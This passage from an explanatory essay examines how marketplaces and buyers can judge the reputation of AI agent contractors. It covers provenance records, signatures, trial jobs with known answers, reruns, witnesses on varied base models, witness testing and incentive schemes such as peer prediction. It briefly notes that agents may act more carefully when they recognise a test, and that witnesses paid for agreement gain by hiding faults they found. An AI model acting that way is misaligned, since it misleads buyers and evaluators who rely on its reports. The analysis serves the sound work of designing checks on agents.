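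Recalculating a score also cannot undo decisions buyers have already made. *MemTX* (2026) proposes a system that reverses an agent's actions where it can and logs the rest as irreversible. A buyer could cancel a job that had not started, but might not recover money it had already paid.

### False declarations and what signatures prove

Bara points out that if independent evidence earns more influence, witnesses gain by hiding their sources. B could claim to have inspected a job of its own and leave rating A out of its record. The contractor could also arrange genuine but worthless roots, for example by having ten associates each buy a tiny job. Each job would have a real payment and a separate log, so the rule would accept all ten.

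A digital signature would prevent some forgeries. It shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. If each job's buyer had to sign the log, B could not invent a job with a well-known company. But a signature cannot show that the signer was honest or correct, or that the record lists everything the signer read. The contractor's ten associates could also all sign truthfully for their tiny jobs.

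Agents may still treat a signature as proof that the content is true. When Louck and colleagues added a valid signature to the software package whose publisher had made a false claim about a rival, the agent chose that package in 69 of 72 cases, compared with all 72 without the signature. The signature showed only who had published the package, but the agent cited it as a reason to believe the claim in half of its replies.

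### Private records and unrecorded causes

Customers may not want others to see their logs. A company might not want competitors to know which contractors it uses, and a customer database contains other people's personal data. Identifying logs only by arbitrary numbers would help, as it would with intelligence sources, but someone who worked out which company a number belonged to could still learn about its business relationships.

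Bara suggests that witnesses could commit to encrypted lists of their roots and prove, without revealing the lists, that they do not overlap. This is still an open problem, and the proof would cover only the roots the witnesses declared.

*Stored Is Not Supported* notes that refusing to show a record can reveal that it exists, so a system that keeps the existence of some records secret may have to give the same answer for secret, erased and missing records. A buyer could then not tell a rating backed by confidential evidence from one with no evidence.

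A complete and honest record can still miss a common cause, because a root is only the earliest thing that somebody recorded. Logs 2 and 3 may describe separate jobs, but if the contractor's software produced both logs, a fault in it could make both jobs look successful. The rule would find no overlap unless the witnesses traced the logs back to the software. Cho and Gupta would have evaluators disclose their identity, data and known ways of failing, and would test whether the sources are in fact varied.

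The base model's training data may also have included old praise for the contractor. If so, all five agents might interpret unclear logs in the contractor's favor. The praise would then influence all five ratings without appearing in any record. Naming the base model alerts a buyer to this possibility but does not show what the model learned.

A marketplace could look for such knowledge by asking the base model to rate the contractor from its name alone, much as Bara asked a model to guess the revenue of companies it had no documents about. If the model already rated the contractor highly, a favorable rating after an inspection would be weaker evidence. Choudhary's check on receipts could miss this problem, because a model may retain enough information to reach the same conclusion without the evidence. Choudhary therefore distinguishes between whether the model would still make a claim and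 whether the remaining sources support it. The experiment measured only whether the model would still make the claim. People would have to read the sources to judge whether they support it.

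## Can first-hand checks, varied witnesses and better incentives protect agent reputation?

Provenance records help only if witnesses declare their sources honestly, and they miss any cause that nobody wrote down. A buyer can also use safeguards that don't depend on such declarations, such as checking the contractor's work directly, consulting witnesses that run on different base models, or changing how it chooses and pays witnesses. The hard case for all three is when ten honest witnesses share a base model that overlooks duplicate customers.

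### Comparing the work with a known answer

The buyer could give the contractor a sample of its database as a trial job, after adding 20 duplicate customers under different spellings. A short program counts how many of them the contractor removed. A contractor that misses one duplicate in ten will find all 20 only 12 per cent of the time, while one that misses one in 200 will find them all 90 per cent of the time. The program compares the result with a list of the added duplicates and uses no language model, so it cannot share the witnesses' blind spot.

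If the buyer's own model invents the duplicates on the list, it will probably leave out the kinds of spelling it fails to recognise. Cho and Gupta warn that if one model writes a procedure, works out its specification, generates the examples and judges the results, every favourable assessment may rest on the same mistaken idea of the goal. Duplicates that the buyer's staff found in the past would be safer.

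Checks against known results can catch mistakes that careful people miss. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), three people judged 100 records of agents using software tools, working from a description of the correct result. A program compared 85 of the records with the correct results and disagreed with the majority judgment on 18. The researchers then checked those 18 against replayed correct results, which supported the program in 16 cases and the majority in none. This check favours the program, which had used the same correct results, but it shows how often people made mistakes when they had only a description.

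### Running the job again

A buyer that doesn't know the right answer can have someone repeat the job and compare the results. This works best when the same input should always give the same output, as in a calculation or a file conversion, and when repeating the job does no harm. Nobody can repeat a payment or a hotel booking just to check it, so checking such jobs requires a simulated copy of the service.

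Live services also change between runs. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests agents on 750 tasks that use live services, and scores them by the effects they produce. For 104 of those tasks, the scoring was inconsistent with the task's own reference run. Human reviewers of one model's results agreed with the automatic grader in 74 per cent of cases. They agreed with its passes, so the disagreements were mostly over work it had failed. A buyer relying on such a check could unfairly damage a good contractor's reputation. Removing the 104 tasks raised every model's score by about six points but left the models' order unchanged, so the check was better at ranking agents than at deciding whether one was good enough.

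Repeating a whole job to check it roughly doubles its cost. A developer's post in the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, the public standard for rating agents, describes a cheaper arrangement that runs a full check only if someone disputes the result. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, and the loser forfeits a deposit. The narrowing takes 11 rounds for a program of four billion steps. Besides cryptographic proofs, the standard allows for certificates from secure hardware, according to Xiong and colleagues.

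All of these methods show that a stated program ran correctly. If the program is a language model that overlooks duplicate customers, a faithful rerun will overlook them again, and the proof will still be valid. The buyer needs a check that can reveal when the witnesses are wrong. A check by an agent on the same base model therefore doesn't count as first-hand here, even if the agent inspects the database itself.

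A buyer can also start with a small real job. The contractor may do good work on small jobs to win a large one, so the trial should resemble the large job in everything but size. AgentValve, a payment system that limits how much money agents can lose to a fraudster, could cap the cost of many such trials. Zhang and colleagues put its fee at about $0.04 to $0.21 for a typical payment. If the buyer reports a bad result, the system permanently cancels the trust that supported the payment, which reduces how much the contractor can take from others later. The cap covers only the payment, not any damage a bad contractor does to a database, so the trial should use a copy.

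### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

Many jobs have no known answer and never recur exactly. Whether a contractor gave sensible advice, for example, is a matter of judgment. Several proposals would collect such judgments from models made by different companies. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes an economy of agents with different owners, governed by rules on a blockchain. For valuable tasks, three agents do the same work and accept a result if at least two agree. Ruan and Zhang plan to use models from several providers, partly so that one faulty or sabotaged model cannot mislead every checker.

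They assume that each checker has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a subtle fault. If the checkers are independent, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

If the three checkers' judgments have a correlation of 0.3, the chance falls to 0.76. With perfect correlation it falls to 0.50, the same as for a single checker. If two of the three collude, it falls to zero. Running five checkers costs 1.67 times as much as running three, and running seven costs 2.33 times as much.

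These figures depend on untested assumptions. Ruan and Zhang did not measure the correlation, but recommend doing so. They also assume that the model providers are honest and that two companies' models for spotting unusual behaviour fail independently. They acknowledge that the failures would not be independent if both models had learned from the same text. The 0.875 figure also counts a fault as caught if any one checker notices it. Under a majority vote, two would have to notice, and the chance of that is only 0.50 even if the checkers are independent. A buyer with several witnesses should therefore investigate even a single specific complaint rather than let the other witnesses outvote it.

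*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) also recommends mixing models, in this case GPT, Claude and Llama. Its formula for a group's error rate is

ρp + (1 − ρ)q

where p is one agent's error rate, ρ is the correlation between errors, and q is the error rate the group would have if its members were independent. Adding members can bring q close to zero but does nothing to ρp. With p = 5 per cent and ρ = 0.1, the group still fails 0.5 per cent of the time, about 1,500 times the paper's target of 3.4 failures in a million. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives the same floor, but points out that it applies only when a common shock makes all the agents right or wrong together. Other groups with the same correlation can do better or worse. For witnesses who are wrong 30 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.3, the floor is 9 per cent. Halving the correlation would halve it, which no number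 of similar witnesses could do.

Using varied models seems to reduce shared errors but not eliminate them. Kim and colleagues found many shared errors between models from different companies. Tieman and Markou found that differences in writing were only modestly associated with fewer shared errors, with a rank correlation of −0.216 on a scale from −1 to 1. Models from two providers can therefore still make the same errors, and a rule requiring two providers would ensure only that they have separate owners, as the EU rule requiring two rating agencies does.

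*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Several models, including one from Google and one from Alibaba, reported the hazard codes of chemicals, and a vote corrected 36 of the 37 cases in which a single model failed. But the tests covered only seven substances. One model's failures all came from one substance and another's from three, so there was a four-in-seven chance that the two would fail on different substances by luck alone. The 36 corrections are mostly repeats of the same few comparisons, and the paper describes them as weak evidence about correlation.

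Witnesses also have to form their opinions separately. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) models five independent agents, each wrong 30 per cent of the time, that average their views before voting. All five then vote the same way, and they are all wrong 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.24 per cent if they don't share their views first. A marketplace could prevent this by hiding existing ratings from a witness until it has submitted its own.

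### Hidden models and weaker witnesses

If a marketplace gives more weight to witnesses with unusual base models, owners will be tempted to claim that their agents run on one. A cryptographic certificate from the provider could settle which model an agent runs on, but Ruan and Zhang report that no major provider offers one. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a register that lists each checking agent's model family, role, permitted data and public key. The key can show who signed a judgment, but not whether the register names the right model.

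Similar writing is some evidence that two agents are related, but an owner can change an agent's style with a single instruction. Wrong answers are harder to disguise. If two agents make the same unusual mistakes on questions neither has seen before, a buyer should treat them as closely related, whatever their owners say. This test also detects shared weaknesses in agents that run on different models, and those weaknesses are the buyer's real concern.

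A requirement for variety can also bring in less accurate witnesses. Suppose one witness is right 90 per cent of the time and the marketplace adds two from other providers that are right 60 per cent of the time. Even if all three are independent, a majority vote is right only 79 per cent of the time. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, a vote among three models agreed less closely with human judges than GPT-4o-mini, the best of the three, did alone. The vote scored 0.41 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.54, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With 100 records, the difference could be due to chance.

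The weaker witnesses are still useful if the buyer weights them by accuracy. Starting from even odds, the good witness alone raises the buyer's probability to 0.90. If both of the others agree, it rises to 0.95, and if both disagree, it falls to 0.80, which still favors the better witness's answer. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* similarly weights each checker by its past reliability. That handles weak witnesses, but a group of reliable checkers on one model would get too much weight unless the system also discounted their shared errors.

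### Testing witnesses before relying on them

A marketplace can measure how accurate its witnesses are, and how often they are wrong on the same jobs, by having them inspect work whose faults are already known. An agent can inspect a hundred databases in an afternoon, and its owner can reset it between jobs so that it doesn't remember the earlier ones. Intelligence services could never have tested the informant Curveball by asking him to report on a hundred factories they already knew about.

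If two witnesses are each right 70 per cent of the time, a hundred databases are enough to tell a copying pair from an independent one. A correlation of 0.3 is harder to measure. It would raise the number of databases on which both are wrong only from about 9 to about 15, and either figure could easily vary by 3 or 4 by chance. Measuring it reliably would take closer to a thousand databases. The marketplace could then use the correlation to discount the two witnesses' ratings.

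Known answers take a lot of work to get where judgment matters most. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), experts checked an automatic judge, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, that graded financial spreadsheets made by AI agents. The judge was right on 96.4 per cent of 1,152 points, but these came from only 12 spreadsheets because the experts' work took so long. The check could not show how the judge would handle kinds of mistakes that none of the 12 contained.

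Good test results may also fail to carry over to live ratings. Margalit and colleagues caution that their models' success in rating one another on questions with known answers does not validate the models' judgments on open-ended tasks. They add that the models may have done well partly because of earlier exposure to the public test questions. Keeping the questions private would avoid this second problem until they leaked.

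Private tests also cannot reproduce everything that affects live ratings. A contractor may supply persuasive reports of its own work or offer a discount in return for praise. An agent that recognises a test may also take more care than usual.

Cho and Gupta would accept an old test result only if everything it depended on still holds. They imagine an agent that matches invoices and has passed twelve checks, three of them on tax. If a new version of the tax software rounds differently, the operator can repeat those three checks and keep the other nine results. This saves the work of repeating nine checks, minus the work of finding out what each result depends on. It would save little when a witness moves to a new base model, since nearly everything the witness does depends on the model, and the marketplace should probably test it again from the start.

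### Who chooses and pays the witnesses?

Before 2008 the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. ERC-8004's plan for independent checks has a similar weakness. According to docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.1*, which documents a software library for the standard, an agent's owner or operator requests the check and names the validator that will carry it out. Quicknode's *Become an ERC-8004 validator* says anyone can be a validator without applying or putting down a deposit. A contractor could therefore have several validators test it privately and file a request only with the one it expects to pass it, as issuers did when they shopped for ratings. It could also set up its own validator. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is presented as a draft, so this may still change.

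Restricting who can write a rating has the same effect. In one version of Ethereum's *erc 8004*, customers need authorisation signed by the agent's owner or operator before they can leave feedback. This would keep out strangers with invented complaints, but would also let the owner or operator refuse authorisation to a customer the agent had disappointed. The version that Xiong and colleagues studied only prevents owners and operators from rating their own agents.

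It would be safer if the buyer or the marketplace chose the validator and paid it the same fee whatever the verdict. In the *ERC-8004* discussion, one participant suggests that the buyer deposit the payment in advance and that both sides agree on what will release it to the contractor. The condition could be a vote in the contractor's favor, a repeat of the job by a third party that both trust, proof that the job ran on secure hardware, or a deadline that passes without a complaint. Agreeing in advance stops the contractor from choosing its judge after seeing the verdicts. But the vote fails if the voters share a blind spot, the hardware proof shows only which program ran, and the deadline protects only a buyer that notices the fault. Repeating the job is the best of the four options if the third party uses a different model or method.

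### Why paying for agreement can reward shared mistakes

Since the truth is hard to establish, a marketplace might instead pay witnesses when they agree. A witness that finds the duplicate customers would then have a reason to keep quiet about them. If it expects four of the five other witnesses to praise the contractor, and it earns $1 for matching a randomly chosen one of them, it can expect to earn 80 cents for false praise and 20 cents for telling the truth.

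*Peer prediction* tries to remove this temptation by paying witnesses according to how well their reports predict one another's. A simple version pays two witnesses for how often they agree about the same contractor, minus how often their reports on different contractors agree. If both praise everyone, they earn nothing, because their reports agree just as often on different contractors as on the same one.

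But the payment rises with any correlation between the witnesses' reports, even if it comes from shared errors. Suppose half of all contractors are good and a perfect score earns $1. Two independent witnesses who are each right 70 per cent of the time agree about the same contractor 58 per cent of the time and about different ones 50 per cent of the time, so each earns the difference, 8 cents. If they are just as accurate but make identical errors, they always agree about the same contractor and each earns 50 cents. Even independent witnesses who are right 90 per cent of the time earn only 32 cents each. An owner who wanted to earn more would switch its agent to the most popular base model, and the marketplace would lose what variety it had.

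These witnesses may all be honestly reporting what they see. Peer prediction is meant to discourage lying, and it can't correct a fault that honest witnesses share. When all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong, about half of their errors were reports of a contradiction that wasn't there, and paying for agreement would have rewarded those errors. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models and proves that, with enough participants and tasks, a participant gains very little by lying. One version of the proof allows participants to start with different beliefs but assumes that these are drawn independently from the same distribution, whereas the beliefs of ten agents on one base model would be closer to a single draw.

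*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) examines spot checks in settings such as peer grading, where a teaching assistant can check a few of the grades students give one another. The method checks each grader with some probability, rewards those who agree with the trusted check, and gives unchecked graders a fixed reward. The paper shows that this creates stronger incentives with fewer checks than many peer-prediction schemes.

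Suppose an honest inspection costs a witness 5 cents and makes its rating correct 90 per cent of the time, while a guess is right half the time. If the marketplace secretly checks one job in ten, a bonus of more than $1.25 for each correct rating on a checked job makes inspecting worthwhile. The trusted checker must not share the witnesses' fault. If it runs on the same base model as the witnesses, the bonus again rewards them for overlooking duplicates.

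### Ten ratings and a decision

The buyer has ten favourable ratings and will hire the contractor only if the probability that it is reliable exceeds 0.8. The buyer should first ask for a trial on a copy of part of its database that contains 20 duplicates its staff have already found. The table's assumptions are that a reliable contractor misses one duplicate in 200, that an unreliable one misses one in ten, and that the contractor passes by finding all 20.

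| What the ten ratings really are | Probability before the trial | If the contractor passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought, or picked from a large number | about 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Copies of one rating | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Separate ratings with an error correlation of 0.6 | about 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Independent | 0.9998 | over 0.9999 | 0.998 |

If the contractor passes the buyer's own test, the buyer can hire it without finding out where the ratings came from. If the contractor fails, the buyer should choose another one unless there is very good evidence that the ratings are independent. A buyer that merely assumed they were independent would hire the contractor despite the failed test.

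If a job doesn't allow a trial, the buyer should ask who chose these ten ratings and whether the contractor rewarded the witnesses for giving them. If the contractor paid for the ratings or picked them from a large number, the buyer should ignore them and return to about 0.50. Otherwise it should ask how often the witnesses have made the same mistakes in tests. If they nearly always err together, the ten ratings count as one, and 0.70 is not enough to hire.

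The buyer could then pay for one more opinion from a witness it chooses itself. This witness should have been right 90 per cent of the time on private tests, with errors unrelated to those of the ten. A favourable report would raise the probability from 0.70 to 0.95, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 0.21. If no such witness is available, the buyer should not hire the contractor.
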